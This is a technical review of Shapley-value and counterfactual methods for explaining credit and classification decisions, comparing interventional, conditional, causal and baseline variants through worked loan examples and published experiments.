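where $y$ runs over the other people in the data, $s$ is 1 if they got the same decision as $x$ and −1 if they did not, and $\alpha$ is a weight that depends on how far apart the two people are. A positive number means that raising the feature should make the same decision more likely. Sliwinski and colleagues derive this form from six axioms. One of them requires that finding an older person who was also refused should strengthen the claim that a refused applicant's age counted against him, and that finding an older person who was approved should weaken it.

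Suppose age and income are on a common scale and $\alpha$ is one over the squared distance. A refused applicant is compared with another refused applicant who is one unit lower on both features, and with an approved applicant who is two units higher on both. The refused neighbour contributes −0.5 to each feature and the approved one −0.25, so each feature's total is −0.75. Raising either feature should therefore make refusal less likely. But the totals would be the same whether the lender used age, income or both. The measure therefore avoids impossible people but can't show which features affected the decision, which is what QII was designed to do. Its results also change with the units used for each feature, and it needs many similar cases. In a test on 12,156 photographs of happy and sad faces, it failed to produce a meaningful explanation for a tilted face, probably because most faces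 in the data were upright.

The objection to unrealistic records is more persuasive when they are impossible than when they are rare. A young person with a high income may well apply to the lender one day, and the models in the example would then give different results for her. Interventional values show that difference in advance. This argument doesn't apply to the 22-year-old with 30 years in the job, because no such applicant could exist.

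### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose of the explanation. They describe interventional values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data". They recommend interventional values for most explanations, on the grounds that the purpose is to explain the model itself. Lundberg and Lee, who had defined SHAP with conditional expectations three years earlier, are among the coauthors.

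In a simulation in the paper, two highly correlated features receive nearly equal conditional values even though the model weights them differently. The model adds the first feature, twice the second and three times the third, and each feature equals 1, against an average of 0. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.99, their conditional values are both about 2.5. An applicant who could change only one feature could not tell from the conditional values that the third has a larger effect on the output.

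Chen and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression trained on LendingClub data to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by either interventional or conditional values. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time in ranked order, and recorded the change in the predicted log-odds of default after each replacement. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking.

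This result was certain in advance because, in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its interventional value, so no other order can lower the risk faster. The experiment shows that interventional values are useful for someone who can edit one field at a time. Real applicants usually can't, since taking a better-paid job, for example, also resets an applicant's time with her employer.

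"True to the Model or True to the Data?" supports conditional values with an example from cancer research. The experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 randomly chosen genes. A lasso, a kind of linear regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others, was then trained to predict the response. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because a gene the model ignored still got credit if it was correlated with one the model used. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would prefer this ranking, even though it credits features the model ignores.

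The researchers found that an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, gave better interventional rankings than the lasso. Biologists who want credit shared among related genes can therefore change the model instead of the explanation.

The name "true to the data" slightly overstates what conditional values do, because they still explain the model's output. If a lender's model wrongly treats part-time workers as bad risks, the conditional values will spread the effect of this mistake across all the features correlated with part-time work, and none of them will show that the prediction was wrong.

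### What a causal graph adds

The conditional value function treats every correlation alike. Age may affect income but not the other way around, and an applicant might reasonably want an explanation that reflects this difference. Two proposals account for it with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

Tom Heskes and colleagues introduced causal Shapley values in 2020. Like Janzing and colleagues, they set features by intervention, but they intervene on the person's real characteristics instead of the fields on the form. If age affects income, setting someone's age also changes the distribution from which the analyst draws her income, but setting her income doesn't change the distribution of ages. A feature can therefore get credit for its indirect effects through other features, even if the model never uses it, but a feature that is only an effect of the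 ones the model uses gets none.

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat proposed in 2019, keep the conditional value function but drop the symmetry axiom and average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. If age comes before income, age gets credit for everything its value reveals about the output, and income gets credit only for what it adds. Sundararajan and Najmi use a fixed order as a counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, because it gives interchangeable features different shares. Frye, Feige and Rowat impose the order deliberately and justify it with the causal graph.

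Both methods require the user to decide which features affect which others. This often can't be determined from the data, because different causal graphs can produce the same correlations. Heskes and colleagues make the task easier by letting the user sort the features into groups and put only the groups in causal order. The user must still say whether the correlations within each group come from hidden common causes or from the features affecting one another. Some of the interventions are also hard to interpret, because it is not obvious what it would mean to set a person's sex or race while leaving her otherwise the same person.

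Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions are causal only under assumptions, which researchers rarely state, about how the data arose. Even interventional SHAP and QII need such assumptions if an applicant reads "income: −60" as a prediction of what a real pay rise would do. Researchers are still developing causal versions, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

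### A lender that leaves out sex

The methods differ most clearly on proxies, features that carry information about something the model doesn't receive. Suppose a lender removes sex from its model and approves all applicants who work full-time and no others. Half of the applicants are women. Sixty percent of the women and 20% of the men work part-time, so the lender approves 40% of women and 80% of men.

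To see what each method gives for sex, an analyst has to add it to the list of features as one the model ignores. That requires knowing the applicants' sex, which some lenders don't record. For the causal methods, suppose that sex affects working hours and that no hidden factor links the two. Two refused part-time workers, a woman and a man, would get these attributions for their decisions:

| Method | Woman: sex | Woman: hours | Man: sex | Man: hours |
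|---|---|---|---|---|
| QII and interventional SHAP | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Conditional SHAP | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Causal Shapley values | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

The conditional figures for the woman come from four average approval rates: 0.6 for everyone, 0.4 for women, 0 for part-time workers, and 0 for women who work part-time. Adding sex first lowers the expected outcome by 0.2, while adding it after part-time work changes nothing, so its average contribution is −0.1. Asymmetric Shapley values count only the order in which sex comes first, which gives −0.2.

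If she asks whether the lender's model used her sex, the interventional value of zero gives the right answer, because changing the entry for sex would not have changed the decision. The lender refused the man for the same reason it refused her. The conditional figures could mislead both of them. She might think being a woman counted against her, and he might think being a man counted in his favor, though the model treated them identically.

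If she asks whether women do worse under this model, an attribution of zero doesn't help her answer this, as with the gender-blind classifiers in the 2016 experiments. The −0.1 reflects women's lower approval rate. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to find out whether a model depends implicitly on a sensitive feature that its designers left out. They note that other methods, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies. Here the approval rates of 40% and 80% are easier to understand than an attribution of −0.1, and anyone who can calculate the attribution can also calculate the rates.

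Neither figure identifies working hours as the source of the disparity. QII can do so if the analyst chooses the gap in approval rates as the quantity of interest. Randomising working hours reduces the gap from 40 percentage points to zero, while randomising sex leaves it unchanged. Averaging each method's attributions over all men and all women, and taking the difference, divides the same gap as follows:

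| Method | Gap credited to sex | Gap credited to hours |
|---|---|---|
| QII and interventional SHAP | 0 | 0.4 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.4 | 0 |

An auditor looking for the field that produces the disparity needs the first row. The last row would suit someone who regards women's shorter working hours as a consequence of their sex and wants to know the total effect of sex. If the auditor regarded hours as an acceptable reason for refusal and put them first in the order, the asymmetric method would also assign zero to sex, so a seemingly technical choice can decide whether the report appears to show discrimination.

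Conditional and causal values agree here because sex affects hours and the model ignores sex. Suppose the list also includes workplace pension membership, which depends on hours and which the model also ignores. Conditional SHAP would give the pension some of the credit because membership is correlated with hours. Its causal Shapley value would be zero, since joining a pension scheme doesn't change anyone's hours. If women and men worked the same hours in the general population, and the lender's advertising had merely attracted more part-time women, the causal value of sex would also be zero, even though the model and dataset would be the same.

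### Estimating conditional values

With two yes-or-no features, the conditional averages are easy to calculate. With exact incomes and ages, there may be no other applicant who matches on even one feature. Sundararajan and Najmi show that in that case, using the raw data gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Whichever feature comes first in the order leaves the applicant as the only match, so it gets the whole gap between her score and the average, and each feature comes first equally often. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data would be enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how near the values have to be, and there is no clear rule for choosing that distance.

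As alternatives, Aas and colleagues suggest assuming that the features follow a normal distribution, modelling their dependence with a more flexible function called a copula, or giving more weight to similar applicants. Frye and colleagues train a neural network to generate the missing values. An analyst can also avoid modelling the features by training a regression model to predict the original model's output from the known features. This works because the conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. But the most accurate version trains a separate regression for every coalition, and 14 features have 16,384 coalitions.

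*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN for these regressions. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It takes a table of examples as input and makes predictions for new rows without further training, so the analyst can reuse it for every coalition.

The true conditional values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen measured how far each estimated coalition value was from the model's actual output, using the average squared difference. This error is smallest for the correct values, though it doesn't reach zero, because some of the features are always missing. They compared many methods, including the assumption of independence on which the standard KernelSHAP shortcut relies. The ranges below cover different versions and settings of TabPFN, with a separate regression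 for each coalition, and the average correlations include only the numerical features:

| Dataset | Features | Average correlation | Error assuming independence | Error with TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (a shellfish) | 8 | 0.89 | 9.144 | 1.142–1.148 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125–0.126 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.129–0.145 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.029–0.030 |

The measurements in the abalone data all increase with the animal's size, so assuming they are independent gives very poor estimates of the conditional values. Someone who runs KernelSHAP on strongly correlated features and describes the result as a conditional expectation, following Lundberg and Lee's definition, could therefore be badly wrong. This isn't an argument against interventional values, which measure something different.

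TabPFN had the lowest error on the abalone and diabetes data. With all eight abalone features, it improved on the previous best method by 3.3% and took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours. The times are not directly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older method on an ordinary one. TabPFN did less well when the model being explained consisted of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. Olsen and Christensen describe it as slightly worse than tree-based regressions in those cases. That is fair for the Adult data, but on the wine data random forests had an error of 0.071, about half that of TabPFN. Many credit models are sums of trees, so the wine result may be more relevant to lenders than the abalone one.

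Speed is still a problem too. On the Adult data, TabPFN took about three days to explain predictions for 162 people, compared with 35 days for a tree-based alternative. Using one TabPFN pass per prediction instead of averaging eight cut the time to about 11 hours with almost no loss of accuracy. A lender also can't use the error measure to determine how far an individual applicant's attributions are from the correct ones, because it averages over coalitions and people and includes an unknown amount of error that no method could remove.

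## What the decision is compared with, and what would have changed it

Interventional and conditional values both depend on whose records supply the replacement values. Merrick and Taly therefore treat every attribution as a contrastive explanation, meaning an account of why one thing happened rather than another. They draw on research in cognitive psychology, according to which people explain a surprising outcome by comparing it with a normal one. For example, if grading software gives an essay a B+, comparing it with essays that got an A− is more relevant than comparing it with all the essays.

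Rathi (2019), in *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, lists three kinds of contrast from the philosophical literature. A refused loan applicant could ask for any of them: "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", "Why did you refuse me and approve my neighbour?" or "Why did you refuse me this year, when you approved me last year?" To match the question, an analyst can use approved applicants, the neighbour (an option QII also offers) or the applicant's own form from last year as the reference cases.

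### One reference case at a time

With a single reference case $r$, the payoff of a coalition $S$ is

$$v_{x,r}(S) = f(x_S, r_{N \setminus S}) - f(r).$$

The Shapley values of this game divide up the difference between the applicant's output and the reference case's. Interventional TreeSHAP averages these values over the reference cases, and Merrick and Taly proved that this average gives the interventional Shapley values for any model. This is true because the interventional payoff is the average of the single-reference payoffs and Shapley values are additive.

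Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 710 points, takes off 120 for a low income and 100 for a missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 600. It refuses an applicant who has both problems and scores 490. Comparing her with each kind of applicant in turn gives:

| Reference case | Share of applicants | Score | Her income | Her missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 40% | 710 (approved) | −120 | −100 |
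| Low income only | 40% | 590 (refused) | 0 | −100 |
| Missed payment only | 10% | 610 (approved) | −120 | 0 |
| Both problems | 10% | 490 (refused) | 0 | 0 |

Her attributions against any group of applicants are weighted averages of these rows:

| Reference group | Average score | Her income | Her missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 630 | −60 | −80 |
| Approved applicants | 690 | −120 | −80 |
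| Approved applicants with a missed payment | 610 | −120 | 0 |

The applicant's form and the lender's model are the same in all three comparisons, but the explanation of her low score changes. When she is compared with all applicants, the main reason is her missed payment. When she is compared only with the half who also have a low income, none of her low score is attributed to her income. When she is compared with the approved applicants, none of whom has a low income, her income becomes the main reason.

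In this example, the comparison with approved applicants also identifies the change that would have helped, a higher income. With that change alone, she would have scored 610 and got the loan. A clean payment record alone would have brought her score to 590, and the lender would still have refused her.

Merrick and Taly made the same comparison with a five-feature model trained on LendingClub data. They explained why a high-income borrower had a predicted default risk of 0.28, which was too high for a lender that accepts 15% of applications.

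| Reference group | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

They are right that someone who saw only the first row would wrongly think that credit score, income and debts didn't matter to the rejection. But the change is modest. The attributions grow by 0.09 in total, the difference between the two average risks, and the two main reasons stay the same.

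### What the average hides

Single-reference values can also differ so much that their average is misleading. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, because its positive and negative values mostly cancelled out. But in more than 60% of the single-reference comparisons, it had the largest attribution of any feature.

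To avoid this, Merrick and Taly suggest grouping the reference cases that give similar attributions and reporting an average for each group. They tried this on the Adult data with a well-educated person for whom the model predicted a surprisingly low chance of a high income. For three of the five features, the results were:

| Reference group | Share of cases | Average prediction | Education | Marital status | Capital gains |
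|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Group 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Group 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Group 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.70 |
| Group 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | +0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Group 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 | +0.01 |

Education raises the prediction in comparisons with group 4 and lowers it sharply in comparisons with group 5, presumably because people in that group have even more education. These effects largely cancel, so education seems to have almost no influence overall. More than half of the reference cases resemble the person whose decision is being explained and contribute almost nothing to any attribution.

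Because the attribution is an average over reference cases, an analyst can calculate a confidence interval for it. With $N$ randomly chosen reference cases and a standard deviation of $s$ among their single-reference values, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{N}$. If the analyst also draws a new random order of the features for each reference case, the same formula covers the error from sampling both the cases and the orders. With 100 reference cases, the hour of the day had an estimated attribution of −10 and an interval from −36 to 15, so the sample was too small to show whether the hour raised or lowered the prediction. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1.

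### Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi call the method with a single reference case Baseline Shapley, and the reference case the baseline. Shapley's theorem holds only once the game is fixed, so they looked for conditions on the model itself that would leave only one method. Four of their conditions are Shapley's axioms applied to the model's features instead of the game's players, with linearity in place of additivity. A dummy feature, for example, must get zero. They add two more:

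- Changing a feature's units or zero point, such as recording income in thousands, changes nothing.
- If the output never falls as a feature rises, giving the applicant a higher value never lowers that feature's attribution.

Baseline Shapley is the only method that meets them all, apart from some technical conditions. The published corollary omits efficiency, but without it a method that gives every feature zero would also qualify. Conditional SHAP breaks the rule about higher values, as it did in the savings-account example.

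The proof relies on a 1999 theorem by Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin about dividing the cost of a service among its users. In their setting, the baseline is zero, nobody's demand is negative, and the cost never falls as demand rises. Sundararajan and Najmi first shift and flip the features so that the baseline becomes zero and none of the applicant's values is negative. They then add a linear function steep enough that the model's output never falls as a feature rises, and subtract that function's attributions at the end. This step works only if there is a limit to how steeply the output can fall, so it doesn't directly cover decision trees or yes-or-no decisions, whose outputs change in jumps.

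The result also depends on accepting the condition about higher values. Integrated Gradients, a method for models with smooth outputs, meets a different condition. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant and adds up each feature's effect along the way. Suppose a lender offers the lower of two limits, and an applicant's income supports a limit of 5 while her collateral supports only 1. Compared with a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole limit of 1 to her collateral, which holds the offer down. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 0.5, because neither raises the offer without the other. Sundararajan and Najmi don't consider either answer clearly better. (They print 2.5 and −1.5 as the Baseline Shapley values for this function, which doesn't follow from their definition.)

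The theorem takes the baseline as given, so it can't tell a lender whom to compare an applicant with.

### The search for a neutral reference

Some researchers have looked for replacement values that carry no information, such as an entirely black image. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, argues that both random and conditional replacements can distort an explanation because they influence the output themselves. In Lu's example, a language model classifies the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. The method measures the effect of "plot" by replacing words in the review. With "brief" in place of "confusing", the model's probability of "negative" was 0.03 when "plot" stayed in and 0.51 when "practice" replaced it. "Plot" therefore appears to make the review much less negative, though much of the difference may come from "practice".

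Lu proposes choosing a replacement value $x'_i$ for which

$$P(y \mid x'_i) = P(y),$$

so that knowing the value leaves the probability of the outcome $y$ unchanged. Lu acknowledges that a value can meet this condition and still be informative in combination with others.

Lu's experiments were on language tasks. For a loan, a neutral income would be one at which the approval rate equals the rate for all applicants, but such an income may not exist. In the example with the 710-point start, the lender approves half of all applicants, but it approves everyone without a low income and nobody with one, so neither group has an approval rate of half. Even if a neutral income existed, a comparison with it might not answer the applicant's question. Merrick and Taly avoid this problem by letting the person who wants the explanation choose the references.

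### Explaining a decision by what would have reversed it

An attribution can use the right reference cases and still not show which changes would have led to approval. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, by Carlos Fernández-Loría, Foster Provost and Xintian Han, argues that the explanation of a decision should consist of those changes. Let $C$ be the decision and $r$ the replacement values, such as the average of each feature. A set of features $E$ is a counterfactual explanation if replacing all of it changes the decision and replacing only part of it does not:

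$$C(x_{N \setminus E}, r_E) \neq C(x), \qquad C(x_{N \setminus E'}, r_{E'}) = C(x) \text{ for every } E' \subsetneq E.$$

One of the paper's examples has three yes-or-no features, all present, and the score $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$. The system acts if the score is at least 1. The score here is 22, which divides into Shapley values of 6, 6 and 10 when the comparison is a case with none of the features. $A_3$ has the largest value but no effect on the decision, because it adds points only if $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those alone is enough to reach the threshold.

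Explaining the decision instead of the score solves this problem, since $A_3$ then gets zero. But Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han show that even these values don't reveal which changes would reverse the decision:

| The system acts if | Values for $A_1$, $A_2$, $A_3$ | What reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Removing both $A_1$ and $A_2$ |
| $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both present | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Removing either $A_1$ or $A_2$ |
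| All three are present, or only $A_1$, or only $A_2$ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Removing any one of the three |

Under the rule in the bottom row, $A_3$ gets zero although removing it would reverse the decision, because its effect is positive in some orders and negative in others and these cancel in the average. Few lenders would use such a rule deliberately, but a complex model might contain something like it.

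The "either" and "both" rules are more ordinary. They have the same Shapley values because they are duals, like the QII and SHAP games, and a game always has the same Shapley values as its dual. An applicant therefore cannot tell from Shapley values whether she has to fix one problem or two.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment and also has either a low income or a new job. An applicant has all three problems, and the reference case has none. The problems can be added to the reference case in six orders. The missed payment triggers the refusal in the four orders where it doesn't come first. Low income triggers it only when it comes second, right after the missed payment, which happens in one order, and the same is true of the new job. The missed payment therefore gets 2/3 of the refusal, and low income and the new job get 1/6 each.

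With a higher income alone, she would still have been refused because of the new job. A clean payment record would have been enough for approval, and so would a higher income together with a longer time in the job. Under the dual rule, the lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment or who has both a low income and a new job. The values are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but a clean payment record on its own would no longer be enough. A feature can therefore have two-thirds of the credit even when changing it alone would not have got her the loan.

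### Loans, advertisements and donations

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* describes similar cases in real data. The researchers trained a logistic regression with 12 features on 71,938 three-year LendingClub loans at 13% interest, then simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted default risk exceeds 23%. They used SHAP to explain the decisions, not the predicted risks. The amount requested was the most important feature for each of the four refused applicants they discuss.

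One of these applicants had six counterfactual explanations and another had fifteen, although SHAP ranked the same features highest for both. The two had only one explanation in common, that the amount was too large. The researchers then limited the second applicant's explanation to the amount and her income, which each had a SHAP value of 0.5. Changing either to the average would have led to approval. When they lowered the risk threshold by 2.5 percentage points, she would have had to change both, but the SHAP values were still 0.5 each.

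Counterfactual explanations also depend on the replacement values. Instead of the averages, the researchers tried values predicted by regressions trained on applicants the system would approve. Almost every explanation involving the loan amount disappeared, and income became the main reason. The researchers interpret this as showing that similar applicants had asked for similar amounts, but it may only reflect duplicated information. All the loans had the same interest rate and length, so the monthly instalment, another of the 12 features, nearly determines the amount. The regression predicted the amount of a $28,000 loan to within $123. The regressions also matched the lower end of each applicant's credit-score range, apparently because the upper end was another feature.

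A second study simulated a company that uses people's Facebook Likes to find customers over 50. One 34-year-old man would have received its advertisement. The researchers ran SHAP five times with 4,100 samples each, and only one page, Paul McCartney's, was among the top three every time. The top three pages were consistent only with eight times as many samples. A search for counterfactual explanations took a tenth of a second and found five pages. Removing his Like from any one of them would have stopped the advertisement.

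The third study is less convincing because it compares explanations of two different outputs. A charity decides whom to write to by multiplying the predicted chance of a donation by its predicted size. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value for the predicted donation size but appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the charity's decision.

### Two different questions

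These results show that attributions are a poor guide to what would reverse a decision. A Shapley value instead measures a feature's average effect over every partial change, and Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han accept that researchers did not design such methods to explain decisions. If an applicant wants to know how heavily her payment record counted compared with her income, a list of changes that would reverse the decision doesn't tell her directly.

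The complete list of minimal sets of changes that lead to approval contains more information than the Shapley values. If further improvements never undo an approval, the list is enough to reconstruct the whole game and so to calculate the Shapley values. The list can't be recovered from the Shapley values, as the dual rules show. But the list can be long. Ten features can produce up to 252 such sets, and anyone who shortens the list has to choose which ones to show. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han suggest giving each change a penalty and searching first for the combinations with the lowest total penalty. For the Facebook advertisements, they gave popular pages lower penalties, which produced explanations that were sometimes longer but easier to recognise.

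### Approved neighbours as the reference

Counterfactual cases can also serve as the reference for an attribution. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) compare each refused applicant with the 100 most similar people whom the model would approve, and calculate interventional SHAP values as usual. Since these neighbours often score only slightly above the threshold, the attributions tend to add up to roughly the applicant's shortfall. In the example with the 710-point start, comparing the applicant with approved people who had also missed a payment gave attributions totalling −120, and she was 110 points short.

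A Shapley value doesn't show whether the applicant should raise or lower a feature, so the method adds an arrow pointing from her value towards the neighbours' average. To test this, Albini and colleagues simulated refused applicants who change only the most important features, in the direction of the arrows, until the model approves them. They measured how far these applicants moved through the ranking of applicants on each feature. The table gives the percentage of cases in which comparison with neighbours led to a shorter distance than comparison with approved cases in general, minus the percentage in which it led to a longer one. All the models were sums of decision trees.

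| Features the person changes | Home equity credit | LendingClub | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| 2 | +3.7 | +1.6 | +15.3 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| 4 | +5.1 | +9.8 | +12.0 |
| 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

Albini and colleagues conclude that their method beats the alternatives on all three datasets, but on both credit datasets it does worse for applicants who change only the top feature. Most of the other gains on the home equity data are small. Some of the advantage may come from the arrows, because the researchers took the comparison method's arrows from correlations in the whole training set, and these can point the wrong way for an individual. Using fewer neighbours doesn't always help. With only the nearest one, the result for five features on the home equity data fell to −31.7.

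Averaging over neighbours can also bring back the original problem. Under the lender's original rule, the applicant with a missed payment, a low income and a new job has two kinds of approved neighbour. If she is compared with someone who differs only in having a clean payment record, her missed payment gets all the credit for the refusal. If she is compared with someone who has a higher income and has been in their job longer, her income and her job get 1/2 each. The average is 1/2 for the missed payment and 1/4 each for income and job, which again doesn't show that a higher income alone wouldn't change the decision. Reporting the two comparisons separately would show what differs in each, but not whether she would need to change both her income and her job.

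Rathi had earlier done the reverse, using SHAP values to find counterfactual cases. The method takes the features that count against the desired result and replaces their values with those from nearby cases until the model's classification changes. In the published example, about a type of iris, the first "counterfactual" flower is identical to the original, so the model can't have classified it differently.

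### From a different output to recourse

A change to the form that would reverse a refusal is recourse only if the applicant can make it. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* gives the example of a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack. If it would not have warned a woman with the same record, his sex is a correct counterfactual explanation, but he can't use it to lower his risk. Giving such features an infinite cost keeps them out of the search. For attributions, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on every feature she can't change, so that those features get zero.

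Comparing an applicant with a baseline of the same age makes the explanation more useful for planning her next application but less useful for challenging the decision. If the lender refused her because of her age, the explanation would still give age an attribution of zero, and she would need a second explanation, with a different baseline, to find out that her age had counted against her.

Even features that people can change rarely change alone. Suppose an applicant scores 560 and would gain 60 points if her income were average. Her score would then be 620, which is enough for approval, so income is a counterfactual explanation for the refusal. But if she has to change jobs to earn more, she may lose the 80 points she gets for her long time with her present employer and end up at 540. The lender's explanation would then be correct about the model but bad advice for her. Other actions improve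 several features at once. Asking for a smaller loan, for example, also lowers the monthly instalment.

Albini and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation ignores these links, since it changes the selected features and leaves the others as they were. It also treats an equal move up the ranking as equally difficult for every feature, although a pay rise might take a month and a longer credit history takes years. They suggest using counterfactual methods that take causes into account, such as one that Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues proposed in 2020 for cases where the causal relationships are only partly known. To give reliable advice, a lender would have to know at least roughly how its applicants' features affect one another, and it may not be able to learn this from its own data.

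## Whether the scores identify the features that made the decision

Critics have shown that a feature can have a negative score without having helped cause a refusal, even when the program calculates the scores exactly. An applicant who reads that her income lost her 60 points will probably conclude that it helped cause her refusal.

### Axioms made for dividing a payoff

Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley's axioms yield a unique way to share a payoff among players, but they doubt that the axioms suit explanations. They are most sceptical of additivity, which a standard game-theory textbook calls "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

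Without additivity, a rule could give nothing to features that have no effect and split the total equally among the others. For the applicant who scored 480, this rule would give −43 to each of her three features, including her long time with one employer, which raised her score. Additivity excludes this rule and makes the Shapley value follow the coefficients of any model that adds up points.

But when a model multiplies its features, the Shapley value can produce the same equal split. Suppose the output is the product of three independent features that each average zero, and a person has the values 1, 2 and 10, so her output is 20. If any value is unknown, the expected output is zero, so each feature gets a third of the 20. Yet raising the first feature by 1 would double her output to 40, while raising the third by 1 would only increase it to 22. Interaction scores would show that each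 feature's effect depends on the others, but they would also be the same for every pair.

The equal shares correctly reflect that each of the three values is equally necessary for the difference between her output and the average, since replacing any one of them with its average would make the output 0. They don't show how a small change in a value would affect the output. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person at $x = 1$ gets an attribution of +2. Any change in $x$ would lower her output, but the positive attribution might lead her to think that a higher $x$ would raise it.

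They also object, as the body mass index example illustrated, that conditional values depend on which features the analyst lists. The choice can even change the ranking. Suppose a lender takes 120 points off anyone who has both a low income and high debts. Each problem affects half of the applicants, and the two are independent. An applicant with both gets a conditional value of −45 for each. If the form records debts in two fields that always agree, and the lender lists both, the values become −50 for income and −20 for each debt field. Income now seems more important than debts, although the lender treats every applicant as before.

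Interventional values have their own weakness, which Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited in 2020. They built models that discriminated against a protected group on realistic records but not on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair. An auditor might still catch such a model by changing only the protected field on real applications, because many of the altered applications would be realistic enough to trigger the discrimination.

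Kumar and colleagues also argue that people prefer to select causes rather than divide credit among them. In their example, taken from the literature on explanation, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people tend to name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation was necessary. The temperature would get 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, as with the lender who refuses anyone with a missed payment and either a low income or a new job. Temperature would score highest, in line with people's preference, so the objection is to giving the mutations any share.

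### Sufficient reasons and irrelevant features

A group around Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang makes a more serious charge: the largest score can go to a feature that played no part in the decision. Their argument begins with a logical definition of a reason. A set of features $S$ is sufficient for a decision $C(x)$ if keeping those features as they are guarantees the decision, whatever the others are:

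$$C(x_S, z_{N \setminus S}) = C(x) \quad \text{for every possible } z.$$

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Defining relevance by the minimal sets of features that someone could change to reverse the decision gives the same relevant features. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the decision or to reverse it.

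Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, construct small classifiers for which the scores conflict with this definition. One works as a rule for a bank that offers a discounted loan to online applicants who hold exactly two of its three other products, hoping they will take the third. The bank refuses a customer who applies online and already holds all three.

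Holding all three products is enough for her to be refused, however she applies. No smaller set is enough, because she would have got the loan if she had lacked any one of them. So her three products are relevant, and applying online is irrelevant.

To calculate the scores, suppose that all 16 combinations of the four features are equally common. The chance of approval then depends on how many of her products are known and on whether it is known that she applied online:

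| Products known | Application route unknown | Online application known |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

Applying online adds 3/16, 1/4, 1/4 or 0, depending on how many products are known. The Shapley value weights these cases equally, so the online application gets 11/64, or about +0.17. The four scores must add up to −3/16, which leaves −23/192, or about −0.12, for each of the three products. The online application therefore has the largest score in absolute terms, although it is irrelevant to the decision.

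The reference distribution affects this ranking. Since all combinations are equally common, the features are independent, and conditional and interventional values are the same. If 90% of customers applied online, applying online would get only +0.03, while each product would still get about −0.12. But the problem also arises when the applicant is compared with a single customer who has none of the products and applies at a branch. Applying online then gets +0.25 and each product gets −0.08.

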